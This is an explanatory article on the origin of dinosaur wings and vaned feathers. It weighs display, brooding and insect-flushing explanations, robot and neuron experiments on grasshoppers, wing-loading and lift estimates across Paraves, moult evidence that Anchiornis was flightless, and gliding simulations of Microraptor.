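A colour pattern is a signal only if other animals responded to it and selection favoured it for that reason, and fossils do not preserve the response. A banded tail could have been meant for a mate, a rival or a predator, and researchers choose between these by comparing the fossil with living animals. Researchers may also favour fossils that suggest display, because bold patterns are the easiest to notice. *Melanin Concentration Gradients in Modern and Fossil Feathers* (2013) noted that researchers had found striking patterns in fossils but not yet subtler ones, such as mottling for concealment.

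A consistent difference between male and female plumage would be good evidence that feathers were used in courtship, but nobody has yet demonstrated one in a non-avian dinosaur. The two *Anchiornis* specimens differ, but sex is only one possible reason. The early bird with the iridescent crest was probably male, but researchers inferred its sex from its long tail feathers, which are themselves probable ornaments. Showing a difference would require several adults of one species whose sex can be established without the feathers, for example from eggs inside the body. Finding no difference would not rule out signalling, because males and females of many living bird species have the same bright plumage.

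Selection for concealment or display could have acted on the earliest feathers while they also served as insulation or touch sensors, because any coat thick enough to keep an animal warm is visible, and a strand that contains melanin has a colour. The fossils do not show which use came first. *Sinosauropteryx* had a patterned coat, and *Beipiaosaurus* probably had ornaments as well as a coat, but both lived at least 45 million years after feathers arose, even on the late date. More elaborate visual effects probably came later. Among theropods, bands within single feathers and iridescence are known only from animals with vaned feathers, which lived tens of millions of years after the first filaments on the early date.

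## What were the first wings for, if they could not fly?

Some animals on the oldest branches of Pennaraptora, the group in which vaned feathers appear, had small fans of these feathers on their arms. Such a fan on a dinosaur that could not fly is called a proto-wing. The best-known belongs to *Caudipteryx*, a turkey-sized oviraptorosaur from Liaoning. Researchers have suggested at least ten uses for it, including courtship, warming eggs, balance and hunting. Many of these would have worked to some degree, so it is hard to find evidence that favours one over the others.

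### The arms and tail of *Caudipteryx*

Talori, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Winged forelimbs of the small theropod dinosaur Caudipteryx*, estimate that *Caudipteryx* weighed about 5 kilograms and that each wing was 24 centimetres long and about 180 square centimetres in area. Both wings together would have covered little more than half a sheet of A4 paper. Park, Son and colleagues (2024), in *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs*, report that the vaned feathers grew towards the end of the arm and at the tip of the tail. No specimen preserves hooklets, so the vanes may have been loose. The animal probably could not raise its arms above the horizontal. Every known specimen has its banded tail feathers folded, so the team inferred the shape of the open fan from a related animal, *Incisivosaurus*.

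In Scientific American's *Robotic Dinosaur Tests How Dinos (and Birds) Got Wings*, Minyoung Son, one of Park's co-authors, asks, "What's the use of half a wing?" Warmth is a poor answer, because Talori and colleagues think vaned feathers were probably no better at insulation than the earlier filaments. If selection produced the vane, the vane must have done something better than a tuft did.

*Caudipteryx* is an imperfect guide to the first proto-wings. It belongs to an early branch of Pennaraptora but lived about 35 million years after the group's earliest known members. Its arms and tail were unusually short even for an oviraptorosaur, and the first animals with vaned feathers may have had longer arms and tails. Park and colleagues argue that longer arms would only have made a display more effective.

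### How much force could the wings produce?

Talori and colleagues calculated the force on the wings of a running *Caudipteryx* in several ways. The simplest uses the standard equation for lift:

*F* = ½ × *ρ* × *S* × *C* × *v*²

Here *ρ* is the density of air (1.21 kilograms per cubic metre), *S* is the area of wing that faces the airflow, *C* is a lift coefficient and *v* is the speed. The team took *S* as half the wing's full area and *C* as 2.0, a value for a wing with gaps between the feather tips. At 8 metres per second, their estimate of the animal's top speed, each wing produces about 0.7 newtons of lift. Together they produce 1.4 newtons, about 3% of the animal's 49-newton weight.

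The other methods gave similarly small forces. A robot with life-sized wings produced 0.55 newtons of lift and 0.29 newtons of drag in a wind of 6 metres per second. A computer simulation with the wing held still at six points of a downstroke gave no more than 0.05 newtons per wing. The highest estimate was just under 4 newtons for both wings, about 8% of body weight, but it assumes the wing was a flat plate held square to the wind. The team's airflow simulation showed that a wing stalls at angles above about 45 degrees, so almost all of that force would have pushed the animal backwards rather than up.

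A backward push could help only a little with braking. Even 3.6 newtons, the force on the plate at top speed, would slow a 5-kilogram animal by only about 0.7 metres per second each second. The force also falls with the square of the speed, so the wings would have helped least as the animal came to a stop, and its feet must have done nearly all the braking.

Turning is harder to rule out. Ostriches seem to use their wings when they turn, and a small force at the end of an outstretched arm can tilt or twist a body that it could never lift. Talori and colleagues did not model true flapping or a single wing held out on its own. Later work by members of the team suggests that the jolting of a run would have made the wings flap without any effort from the animal. Zhao, one of those members, says in Lab Manager's *Running May Have Made Dinosaurs' Wings Flap before They Evolved to Fly* that this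 motion could not have lifted the dinosaur, but that flapping may be older than gliding.

Another proposal is that proto-wings helped animals run up slopes, as some young birds do by flapping. Talori and colleagues think early oviraptorosaurs were too heavy for their wings to do this, and conclude that their results are consistent with wings that first evolved for another purpose, such as display. But the small forces they calculated are equally consistent with any other use that doesn't depend on aerodynamic force, so they don't directly support display.

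### What each explanation predicts

Park and colleagues compared ten explanations by what each predicts about where the feathers grew, whether they had bright patches and whether the sexes differed. The table shows eight of them. The "camouflage" explanation predicts that a hunter was inconspicuous.

| Proposed use | Position of feathers | Bright patches | Do the sexes differ? | Main mismatch with early pennaraptorans |
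|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtship and rivalry | End of arm, tail | Yes | Yes | No proven sex difference |
| Brooding | End of arm, tail | No prediction | No | None, though the tail's role is uncertain |
| Flapping while running | End of arm | No prediction | No | Limited arm movement |
| Balance while leaping at prey | End of arm, tail | Camouflage | No | Banded tail |
| Insect net | End of arm | Camouflage | No | Short arms, banded tail |
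| Pinning down prey | End of arm, tail | No prediction | No | No hooked claws on the feet |
| Gliding | Near the body | No prediction | No | Feathers at the wrong end of the arm |
| Flushing prey | End of arm, tail | Yes | No | None |

The position of the feathers at the end of the arm rules out gliding but is compatible with every other explanation in the table. Their colour counts against stealth hunting, but palaeontologists know the colour patterns of only a few early pennaraptorans.

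The team also designed the comparison, which included its own proposal that the wings flushed insects out of hiding. That proposal combines several others, since the dinosaur would have used its wings to startle prey, steer during the chase, and perhaps trap the prey at the end. An explanation with this many parts can match more of the anatomy without being more likely to be true.

**Insect nets and pinning.** John Ostrom proposed in the 1970s that small predators used feathered arms to knock down insects. *Caudipteryx* had short arms and a long neck, so its beak would probably have reached an insect before its wings did. Others have suggested that a predator stood on its prey, flapped for balance and spread its wings around the animal to stop it escaping. This suits dromaeosaurs with large hooked claws on their feet, but the earliest pennaraptorans had no such claws. Talori and colleagues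 add that early oviraptorosaurs were probably herbivores.

Early feathered arms may well have been used for brooding, though not necessarily as their first use. Palaeontologists have found *Citipati*, a later oviraptorosaur, crouched on a nest with its arms spread, and feathers on those arms could have warmed or shaded the eggs. Brooding fossils are known only from pennaraptorans, the same group that had vaned feathers, which hints at a link. But the skeletons preserve the posture and no arm feathers, and *Citipati* lived about 50 million years after *Caudipteryx*. Brooding also doesn't explain the bands on the tail of *Caudipteryx*, and a fan at the tip of the tail is badly placed to cover eggs under the body.

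**Courtship.** Scott Persons and Philip Currie were sceptical that the first simple feathers were for display, but they think display explains the vaned ones. *Sex appeal helped dinosaurs take flight* (Lyle, 2019) summarises their argument that evolution rarely makes a jump as large as the one from hairlike strands to a flight feather. If mates preferred larger, flatter and stiffer fans, each small change would have helped attract them long before any animal could fly. Steve Brusatte likewise suggested to Inverse that the first wings may have been "advertising billboards" that attracted mates and intimidated rivals.

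Display can also explain why vanes evolved, because a vane has more room for patterns than a tuft. PBS Wisconsin's *Did These Feathered Wings Evolve to Be Scary?* questions whether communication alone was a strong enough pressure to produce such a complex feather. This is hard to assess from living birds. Peacocks show that mate choice can produce very elaborate plumage, but their ancestors already had vaned feathers. Persons also concedes that nobody has yet found a clear difference between male and female plumage in dinosaurs.

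### Did *Ornithomimus* grow its wings late?

The age at which wings grew could help show what they were for, which comparing the sexes has not done. Young animals would not have needed wings for courtship or brooding, but they would have needed them as much as adults did for hunting. The main evidence comes from *Ornithomimus*, an ostrich-like dinosaur from outside Pennaraptora. In 2012, palaeontologists studying specimens from Alberta reported that a juvenile had only filaments, while an adult had dark marks along its forearm bones, which they interpreted as traces of large shafted feathers. They inferred that the animal grew wings only at maturity and used them for courtship or brooding.

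The inference depends on very few skeletons, and a juvenile's wing feathers might have left no marks if they were smaller or less firmly attached. Critics have also questioned whether vaned feathers made the marks, since the bare quills on a cassowary's wing might leave similar ones. If vaned feathers did make them, such feathers are older than Pennaraptora, and *Caudipteryx* is even further from their origin. *Ornithomimus* was much larger than *Caudipteryx* and too heavy to fly, so at least in that lineage the wings could not have been a step towards flight.

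### Flushing insects

Some living birds spread or flick their wings and tails to startle insects out of hiding, then chase them. The painted redstart, the northern mockingbird and the greater roadrunner all hunt this way. The ornithologist Piotr Jablonski, who studies this behaviour, and several colleagues first presented at a 2005 conference the idea that dinosaurs did the same, according to Science in Poland.

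Startling prey works as a way to hunt, even though it gives the insect a chance to escape, because a grasshopper cannot judge a predator's distance, size or type well. Its eyes are too coarse and too close together. It has a simple circuit that makes it jump when a dark shape grows quickly in its view. Jumping saves it from most predators, so selection preserves the reflex, and a few unusual predators can exploit it. Biologists call this the rare-enemy effect. It would stop working if too many predators used the trick, because insects that stayed still would then survive more often.

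Park and colleagues think that proto-wings could have grown through a feedback loop. Bigger displays would have flushed more prey, which led to more chases. Larger, stiffer feathers would have helped the dinosaur turn and brake during those chases, and also made the display stronger. The loop needs both effects, but the forces that Talori and colleagues calculated are small, so the help with turning and braking would have been weak at the size of *Caudipteryx*. On the display effect, Smithsonian Magazine quotes Jablonski as saying that birds with larger wing displays catch more insects for their nests.

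### The robot

To test whether the display would have worked, the team built a life-sized robotic *Caudipteryx* with an aluminium frame, a covering of black felt, and wings and a tail fan of black paper. To decide how far the arms should move, they compared the shoulder joints of *Acrocanthosaurus*, a theropod more distantly related to birds, and *Bambiraptor*, a closer relative. The robot raised and spread its arms in 0.42 seconds, paused for 0.2 seconds and folded them in another 0.42. This was slower than a roadrunner, which spreads and folds its wings in about 0.23 seconds, because the motors could not move that fast.

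In August and September of 2020 and 2021, the researchers took the robot to two trails in South Korea and placed it in front of wild male *Oedaleus infernalis* grasshoppers. If an insect stayed put, they moved the robot closer with a long beam and repeated the display. They switched between treatments after every three to five insects, so that time of day could not favour one of them. They also played the sound of the motors through a speaker on a motionless robot, to check whether the noise was scaring the insects.

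| Test | What the grasshopper faced | Fled |
|---|---|---|
| Wings present or absent, five displays from 100 to 20 cm | Motor noise only | 2 of 46 |
| | Moving arms without wings | 20 of 43 |
| | Moving arms with wings | 42 of 45 |
| Position of the wings, at 35 cm | No wings | 1 of 30 |
| | Wings near the body | 10 of 30 |
| | Wings at the end of the arm | 27 of 30 |
| Colour, at 40 cm | Plain black wings | 3 of 30 |
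| | Black wings with white patches | 15 of 30 |
| Tail fan, displays at 80 and 60 cm | No fan | 0 of 30 |
| | Fan of 262 square cm, the size inferred from fossils | 13 of 48 |
| | Fan of 524 square cm | 27 of 48 |

The wings in the position test had the same area, 128 square centimetres, wherever they were attached. A wing at the end of the arm sweeps through a wider arc, so it changes more quickly in the insect's view. Grasshoppers sometimes fled as the arms folded, so the team tested the folding movement alone at 35 centimetres, and 7 of 20 fled, compared with 27 of 30 in the full display. Park and colleagues conclude that the opening movement matters most.

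The contrasts between treatments are large, but the rates vary from one experiment to another. With plain black wings, 27 of 30 grasshoppers fled at 35 centimetres in the position test, but only 3 of 30 fled at 40 centimetres in the colour test. In the first experiment, 25 of 45 had fled by the time the robot had displayed at 40 centimetres. The five-centimetre difference may matter a great deal to a grasshopper, and weather or the number of displays the insect had already seen could also have affected the results. The experiments are therefore good evidence that wings, white patches and a bigger tail make grasshoppers more likely to flee, but they are a poor guide to how many insects a real dinosaur would have flushed.

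The tail result also depended on posture. When the robot stood normally, its body hid the tail, so the team tipped it 40 degrees forward. This put its head only about 10 centimetres from the insect at the 60-centimetre mark. A dinosaur that had already seen an insect at that range could have caught it without a display, so raising the tail would have helped only with insects the dinosaur had not noticed.

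### Recordings from escape neurons

The team then studied the circuit that triggers the jump. In grasshoppers, a large neuron behind each eye, the LGMD, responds to approaching objects and passes its signal to another neuron, the DCMD, which carries it towards the nerves that control the legs. A higher peak firing rate in the DCMD makes a jump more likely. The team showed three grasshoppers animations of a displaying *Caudipteryx*, with and without wings, and recorded each insect six times per animation.

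The neurons fired in two bursts, one as the arms opened and one as they folded, and on average both were stronger when the animal had wings. In the busiest 25 milliseconds of the opening movement, wings raised the average number of electrical pulses from 3.3 to 6.7 in one insect and from 4.0 to 7.5 in another, but the number hardly changed in the third, from 6.0 to 6.2. The eighteen recordings came from only three insects, so they are not eighteen independent tests. They suggest a plausible mechanism for the field results but add little statistical support.

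*Display functions of dinosaur proto-wings before powered flight*, a 2026 preprint by Park, Son and colleagues, extended the animations to a range of movements that early pennaraptorans could plausibly have made. Proto-wings and tail feathers made the displays more effective across that range. The preprint concludes that early vaned feathers served in "diverse signaling contexts" and that flight came later. Science News' *If wings came before flight, what were they for?* reported the work under the narrower heading that early wings helped hunt prey.

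The narrower reading fits the evidence better. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Simulated Dinosaurs Show Wings First Lured Insects to Prey*, the animals that watched the animations were locusts. A locust's escape neuron is a reasonable stand-in for that of a dinosaur's prey, but a much poorer one for the brain of a potential mate, which would have had to find the display attractive rather than alarming.

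### What can a grasshopper's reaction show about a dinosaur?

The experiments show that if a *Caudipteryx* had spread its arms in front of an insect with this kind of reflex, the feathers would have made the insect more likely to flee. Mesozoic insects probably had such a reflex, since grasshoppers and their relatives are an ancient group, and flies and crabs also flee from looming shapes. But birds have hunted grasshoppers for more than 100 million years, so modern grasshoppers may react more or less strongly than Cretaceous insects did.

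The experiments do not establish whether the dinosaur ever made the display. Park and colleagues write that their experiments are not meant to show that birds and dinosaurs inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, and that the argument rests on "an analogy" between the two. Flushing prey evolved many times in separate groups of birds, which makes it more plausible that it could have evolved in a dinosaur. But only a small proportion of birds hunt this way, although nearly all have larger wings than *Caudipteryx* had. Feathers that could flush insects are therefore weak evidence that an animal used them that way.

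The comparison with bare arms also leaves out arms with filaments, the stage that matters most for the origin of vanes. The ancestors of *Caudipteryx* probably had such arms, but the robot's wingless arms had only a smooth stocking. Park and colleagues say that any increase in the visible area of the forelimb would help to flush prey, whether from feathers without vanes or from a membrane of skin. A fringe of long filaments might have startled grasshoppers nearly as well as the paper sheets did. Testing a fringe against a sheet of the same outline would show whether vanes trigger the reflex any better.

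The robot did not chase insects either, so the experiments measured whether insects fled, not whether a dinosaur could have caught them. In living birds, flushing more insects leads to catching more. A flightless dinosaur would have had to catch them on foot, as a roadrunner does, and a grasshopper that took off from 60 centimetres away had a head start. Quantum Zeitgeist quotes Corwin Sullivan, a palaeontologist and co-author of Talori's study, as saying that the work shows "rather elegantly and persuasively" that flushing is possible.

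Park and colleagues also allow that the feathers and their colours may have evolved for another purpose and later been co-opted for hunting. If so, the first fans could have evolved for courtship or brooding, then grown larger because they helped flush prey.

Diet is the easiest part of the idea to check against fossils. Several *Caudipteryx* skeletons contain gastroliths, stones swallowed to grind food, which usually suggest a diet of tough plants. Park and colleagues reply that some lizards may use stones to grind hard-shelled insects, and that many flush-hunting birds also eat plants. Insect remains in a *Caudipteryx* stomach would fit the idea but would not show how the animal caught them.

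## When did feathers begin to carry weight in the air?

The proto-wings of *Caudipteryx* produced too little force to lift it, so feathers must have begun to carry weight in some other animal. Most biomechanical estimates place this change within Paraves (birds, dromaeosaurs and troodontids), a group that included small animals with large wings. *Archaeopteryx*, about 150 million years old, is the oldest animal with good evidence of flight. But since 2024 some researchers have argued that *Caudipteryx* and the older *Anchiornis* descended from animals that could fly. If they are right, flight is older than any known fossil wing, and vaned feathers may have served another function only briefly, or not at all, before they were used to fly.

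### Lift and wing loading

A wing moving through air pushes some of it down, and the air pushes the wing up. This upward force, called lift, is proportional to the wing's area and to the square of its speed. Wing loading is an animal's weight divided by its wing area, in newtons per square metre. The higher it is, the faster the wings must move to hold the animal up. Large animals are at a disadvantage because weight grows faster than wing area as a body gets bigger.

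Dececchi, Larsson and Habib (2016), in *The wings before the bird*, calculated the share of its own weight that a flapping animal could support:

*bw* = ½ × *C* × *ρ* × (*f* × *A* + *U*)² × *S* / (9.8 × *M*)

As in the lift equation for *Caudipteryx*, *C* is the lift coefficient (how well the wing turns moving air into lift), *ρ* the density of air and *S* the wing area. The wing beats *f* times a second over a distance *A*, while the body, of mass *M*, moves at speed *U*. The sum in brackets is the effective speed of the wing, *v*. Since 9.8 × *M* / *S* is the wing loading, *W*, the speed needed for a given level of support is:

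*v* = √(2 × *bw* × *W* / (*C* × *ρ*))

The lowest level of support that mattered in the study was 6% of body weight, a figure taken from chicks of the chukar, a partridge that flaps its wings as it runs up steep slopes. The youngest chicks that do this produce a force of about 6 to 10% of their weight, enough to climb slopes of nearly 65 degrees, slightly steeper than they can manage with their legs alone. Climbing a nearly vertical surface takes a force of at least 50% of body weight.

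Assuming a lift coefficient of 1 and an air density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, we can estimate the speed at which wings support a given share of an animal's weight. One *Caudipteryx* specimen has a wing loading of 631 newtons per square metre, so its wings need an effective speed of √(2 × 0.06 × 631 / 1.225), or about 7.9 metres per second, to support 6% of its weight. The smallest *Microraptor* in the study, a four-winged dromaeosaur with a loading of 46 newtons per square metre, needs about 2.1 metres per second. To support their full weight, the two animals need 32 and 8.7 metres per second, respectively.

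*Caudipteryx* could perhaps have sprinted at 7.9 metres per second, since Talori and colleagues put its top speed at 8, but it could not have run up a steep slope that fast. The estimate that its wings supported 6% of its weight also depends on a generous figure for wing area. Talori and colleagues estimated less than half that area, so they found that the wings supported only about 3% of its weight at the same speed.

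### Why unequal vanes matter

A feather that carries a load also has to keep its shape. On a thin, flat surface, lift acts as if it were concentrated about a quarter of the way back from the front edge. In a feather with equal vanes, that point lies ahead of the shaft, so the lift twists the front edge upwards. The steeper angle produces more lift, which twists the feather further and may make it flutter. If the rear vane is three times as wide as the front one, the shaft lies a quarter of the way back, directly under the point where the lift acts.

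*Potential for Powered Flight Neared by Most Close Avialan Relatives* (Pei, Pittman and colleagues, 2020) gives this 3:1 vane ratio as the minimum for a stable feather. *Microraptor* had unequal vanes that fell short of it, which the paper suggests may have limited the animal to fairly short flights. But many early birds that otherwise seem able to fly fell short too. Overlapping feathers can brace one another, so a low ratio is a bigger problem for the separated feathers at the wingtips of many modern birds than for a continuous wing. Vane asymmetry is therefore better as evidence that air forces mattered to an animal than as a test of whether it could fly.

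### Which animals had enough wing?

Dececchi and colleagues applied their formula to 45 specimens, 34 of them from dinosaurs that were not birds, with body masses from about 60 grams to 18 kilograms. They tested three ways flapping might have been useful before flight: running up slopes, running faster on flat ground, and leaping. For each animal they tried three wingbeat angles (50, 70 and 90 degrees) and three estimates of how fast it could flap.

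The table shows some of the results for running up slopes at 1.5 metres per second, the speed of an adult chukar, with the widest wingbeat. The required speeds come from the formula above, again with a lift coefficient of 1.

| Animal | Wing loading (N/m²) | Wing speed for 6% of weight (m/s) | Wing speed for full weight (m/s) | Weight supported in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Caudipteryx* | 631 | 7.9 | 32 | 1–2% |
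| *Zhenyuanlong*, a 12-kg dromaeosaur | 515 | 7.1 | 29 | 1–4% |
| *Similicaudipteryx*, an oviraptorosaur | 345 | 5.8 | 24 | 2–5% |
| *Anchiornis*, larger specimen | 146 | 3.8 | 15 | 9–12% |
| *Anchiornis*, smaller specimen | 70 | 2.6 | 11 | 22–24% |
| *Archaeopteryx*, heavier mass estimates | 51–70 | 2.2–2.6 | 9–11 | 25–47% |
| *Microraptor*, smallest specimen | 46 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 43–50% |

Nine of the 34 non-avian specimens reached 6% under at least one set of assumptions, and all nine belonged to Paraves. They were three *Microraptor*, two *Anchiornis*, and one each of *Aurornis*, *Eosinopteryx*, *Changyuraptor* and *Sinornithosaurus*. When the team lowered the running speed to that of a young chick, *Sinornithosaurus* no longer reached 6%.

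No animal outside Paraves met the threshold for any of the three behaviours. At best, flapping made these animals run 17% faster or jump 8% higher, and it supported no more than 15% of their weight at take-off. Young animals did no better. A hatchling *Similicaudipteryx* weighed about as much as a 17-day-old chukar but had 5.8 times the wing loading. *Microraptor* was the only non-avian dinosaur that could support its full weight at ordinary take-off speeds. *Archaeopteryx* could too if its body was light, but several specimens fell short if the heavier mass estimates are right.

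The paravians *Mei*, *Mahakala* and *Xiaotingia* also gained little from flapping, though they were about the same size as the successful animals. Dececchi and colleagues conclude that forelimb feathers grew larger mainly for uses other than movement, such as display or brooding, until the wings were large enough for flapping to be worthwhile.

### How far to trust the estimates

Feathers, muscles and wingbeats rarely survive well enough to measure, so the team filled the gaps with assumptions that mostly favoured flight:

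- **Wing area.** They assumed a fully stretched wing with no gaps from tip to tip. For a well-known *Archaeopteryx* in Berlin, this gave an area 15% larger than an earlier estimate.
- **Feather length.** Where the wing feathers were missing, they used the length in a close relative.
- **Wingbeat.** They used flapping rates from living birds at take-off. Most non-avian dinosaurs could not have reached the 90-degree stroke, because the shoulder socket faced partly downwards.
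- **Muscle.** They assumed that forelimb muscle made up 10% of body mass. One estimate for the main flight muscle of *Archaeopteryx* is only 0.5%.
- **Speed.** The formula adds the speed of flapping directly to that of running, although a wing beats mostly across the direction of travel.

Because these assumptions are generous, the failures are more convincing than the successes. An animal that cannot support 6% of its weight with a modern bird's wingbeat almost certainly could not have done so with its own, but an animal that passes might fail with more realistic figures. With a 50-degree wingbeat, for example, no non-avian dinosaur or *Archaeopteryx* supported more than 33% of its weight while running up a slope.

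One objection to the 6% threshold is that even 1% might have helped an animal survive. Dececchi and colleagues reply that nobody can test a benefit with no physical threshold, and that their generous figures already allow for marginal cases. This is a good reply for running up slopes, where too little force gives no benefit. It is weaker for leaping, turning and braking, where the researchers accept that a gain of a few per cent could have mattered. The study is therefore evidence against steep climbing and take-off outside Paraves, but it does not rule out smaller uses of aerodynamic forces.

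The Chicago *Archaeopteryx*, described in 2025, had long upper-arm feathers. Without them, air would have leaked between wing and body and reduced the lift. The assumption of an unbroken wing is therefore fair for *Archaeopteryx*, but it may overestimate the lift of animals that had no such feathers.

### Flight potential across the family tree

Pei and colleagues applied two limits taken from living birds to 43 kinds of dinosaurs and early birds with vaned feathers, avoiding uncertain figures such as flapping rate and running speed. Wing loading had to be no more than 2.5 grams per square centimetre, about 245 newtons per square metre. Specific lift, the lift an animal's flight muscles can produce per kilogram of its body, had to be at least 9.8 newtons, the weight of a kilogram. They also used ancestral-state estimation to infer body and wing measurements for the animals at the forks of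 the family tree, and calculated both quantities for those ancestors.

Every animal outside Paraves was far over the limit for wing loading. The lowest value among them, about 6 grams per square centimetre, was higher than in living flightless ducks and cormorants. All the early birds were within the limit, as were five dromaeosaurs: *Bambiraptor*, *Buitreraptor*, *Changyuraptor*, *Microraptor* and *Rahonavis*. Of these, only *Microraptor* and *Rahonavis* also reached the minimum for specific lift. *Rahonavis* was the strongest candidate because its forearm was longer than its thigh bone, which suggests very large wings. *Microraptor* fell slightly short under the strictest assumptions about muscle power, but passed comfortably if its flight muscles made up 13 to 15% of its mass instead of 10%. Flight muscles average about 18% of body mass in living fliers.

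An animal can easily meet the wing-loading limit and still be unable to fly. A one-day-old chukar has a wing loading of about 170 newtons per square metre, well within the limit, but cannot fly or even flap its way up a steep slope. Specific lift is a more demanding test, but it depends on muscles that no fossil preserves.

*Microraptor* and *Rahonavis* sit on separate branches of the dromaeosaur family, and the ancestors between them and birds fail the tests. Pei and colleagues therefore infer that the potential for powered flight evolved at least three times, once in birds and twice in dromaeosaurs. Many of those ancestors came close to passing, which the researchers take as a sign that several lineages used their wings to help them move before any could fly.

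The number of times flight evolved depends on how the family tree is drawn. Pei and colleagues place *Anchiornis* and its close relatives, the anchiornithines, among the earliest birds, but other researchers have placed them with the troodontids. Pei and colleagues also conclude that most anchiornithines had the potential to fly, but advise caution because these animals had symmetrical feathers and little room for flight muscle, and at least *Anchiornis* had no bony breastbone. *Anchiornis* became the main test case for the opposing view.

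### Did flightless dinosaurs descend from fliers?

In a newer version of the 1990s sceptics' idea, birds and oviraptorosaurs shared an ancestor that could fly, but *Caudipteryx* was not a flightless bird. In *Functional constraints on the number and shape of flight feathers*, Kiat and O'Connor based this argument on the primaries, the long feathers attached to the hand.

According to the Field Museum's *The hidden rule for flight feathers* (2024), Yosef Kiat examined museum specimens of 346 living species from every order of birds. All the fliers had between 9 and 11 primary feathers with asymmetrical vanes. Flightless birds varied much more, from no primaries in emus to more than 40 in penguins. Kiat and a colleague mapped these numbers onto the family tree of birds and found that they change only over very long periods. They then looked at 65 fossils from 35 species. *Caudipteryx* had 9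 primaries, like a flier, but its vanes were almost symmetrical and its wings were too small for flight. The researchers infer that its ancestors flew, and that it lost the asymmetrical vanes while keeping the same number of primaries.

The number of primary feathers may not be a reliable sign of flying ancestry. All living birds inherited their wings from one flying ancestor, so a number that changes slowly would be similar in most of them whatever had fixed it. The variety among flightless birds suggests that flight keeps the number steady once an animal can fly, but it doesn't show that flight set the number originally. *A large, short-armed, winged dromaeosaurid* describes about 10 primaries in *Zhenyuanlong*, whose wings were far too small for flight. Perhaps it also had flying ancestors, or perhaps about ten feathers fitted on the hand of an early pennaraptoran, and birds later kept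 that number because it worked.

Anchiornithines had 20 to 28 primaries, far more than any living flier. Kiat and O'Connor interpret this as another case of lost flight, in which the number had time to drift. Because the number drifts slowly and *Anchiornis* lived about 160 million years ago, its flying ancestors would have to be considerably older, but no wings of that age are known. O'Connor told the museum that researchers are probably still missing some of the earliest stages of wing evolution. That is reasonable, but the fossils do not yet directly support the idea that anchiornithines lost flight.

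### A moulting *Anchiornis*

The way birds moult, or replace worn feathers, reflects how much they need their wings. Most flying birds shed a few wing feathers at a time, in the same regular order on both wings, so they can keep flying. Some waterbirds shed them all at once and hide until the new ones grow. Only a few flightless birds, such as the ostrich, the flightless cormorant and the kākāpō, replace them in no fixed order.

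Kiat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Wing morphology of Anchiornis huxleyi and the evolution of molt strategies*, looked for this pattern in nine fossils. The dark tips of the wing feathers of *Anchiornis* lined up to form four bars across the wing. A growing feather's dark tip would be out of line, so the team could identify the feather even where its outline was blurred. All nine fossils had growing feathers scattered along the wing, in different places on the left and right. The team compared them with 143 flightless cormorants and found that 79% of the birds were in the middle of an irregular moult, which often also differed between the two wings.

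The structure of the wing also suggests that *Anchiornis* was flightless. Coverts are the smaller feathers that overlap the base of the primaries. In living fliers, the longest row of coverts extends over an average of 48% of the wing's length, but in *Anchiornis* it extended over more than 80%. Among living birds, extra rows of coverts occur only in flightless lineages such as penguins.

These findings make it unlikely that *Anchiornis* depended on flight and show the limits of tests based on wing loading. Such tests model the wing as airtight, but the primaries of *Anchiornis* were narrow and at least partly open-vaned. The smaller *Anchiornis* that performed well in the 2016 study was also in heavy moult, according to Kiat and colleagues, so its wing was not typical of the species.

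The ancestors of *Anchiornis* may have flown. Kiat and colleagues estimated an 89.2% probability that the ancestral moult in Paraves was regular, as it is in fliers, which would mean that *Anchiornis* had lost this pattern. But the estimate relies on few fossils, because they rarely preserve moult, while the tree includes many living birds that moult regularly. *Microraptor* is the best early example of regular moult. Kiat, Balaban and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Molt in a Feathered Dinosaur and Implications for Early Paravian Ecology*, found that it replaced its wing feathers in sequence and concluded that it needed to fly all year round.

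Other papers leave open whether the ancestor moulted in a regular order. *Reinterpretation of purported molting evidence in the Thermopolis Archaeopteryx* disputes a claim of regular moult in *Archaeopteryx* and allows that early paravians may have moulted irregularly until they flew well enough to benefit from a regular order. *Rarity of molt evidence in early pennaraptoran dinosaurs suggests annual molt evolved* also suggests that irregular moult may have been common among early pennaraptorans that could not fly. An orderly moult is as unnecessary for an animal that has never flown as for one that has stopped flying.

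### What lost flight would do to the usual order

If *Caudipteryx* and *Anchiornis* both descended from fliers, feathers would still be older than flight, because *Sinosauropteryx* and other theropods with filaments branched off before Pennaraptora. But vaned feathers could have been first used for flight, or at least gliding. The fans of *Caudipteryx* would then be the remains of larger wings, put to new uses as an ostrich's are. Experiments on what those fans could do would show how wings can be useful after flight is lost, but not how they began.

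If vaned feathers made the disputed marks on the arms of *Ornithomimus*, those who argue that flight began early would have to date it even earlier or accept that vaned feathers came before flight.

The shoulder is another difficulty for the idea that oviraptorosaurs and Paraves had a flying ancestor in common. The socket turned to face sideways only in Paraves, so either the shared ancestor flew with arms it could hardly raise above the horizontal, or the shoulder of oviraptorosaurs changed back. A glider would have needed to raise its arms less than a flapping animal. Loss of flight is common, though, and has happened in more than 30 lineages of living birds. On balance, the evidence that *Anchiornis* was flightless is good, but the evidence that it or *Caudipteryx* had flying ancestors is much weaker.

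### What kind of flier was *Microraptor*?

*Microraptor* had wings on its legs as well as its arms. Chotard, Wang and colleagues studied 16 specimens in detail and found feathers all the way down the leg except on the toes (*New information on the Hind limb feathering, soft tissues and skeleton*, 2025). Two layers of long feathers on the foot had closed, asymmetrical vanes, so the leg resembled a modern bird's wing more than any other known leg does.

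In *Microraptor reveals specialized gliding capabilities in multiwinged early paravians*, Hefler, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of evidence, from more than 100 fossils, to build a computer model of a gliding animal. They gave it a mass of 0.68 kilograms, held its wings rigid and legs spread, and simulated the airflow at body angles from 0 to 60 degrees. The lift coefficient, based on the area of the front wing, peaked at 1.83 near 30 degrees. At steeper angles, the air separated from the wings and lift fell.

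The front wing also affected the air reaching the back one, which at 10 metres per second added lift worth up to 4.6% of the animal's weight. The outer part of the leg wing flared backwards, so the swirl of air that forms at a wingtip ran along its upper surface and added lift instead of trailing off behind. Hefler and colleagues think *Microraptor* evolved towards using these effects. The shape produced them in the simulation, but selection may have favoured the flare for some other reason. The simulated wings were fixed, so the model can't show whether the animal could also have flown by flapping.

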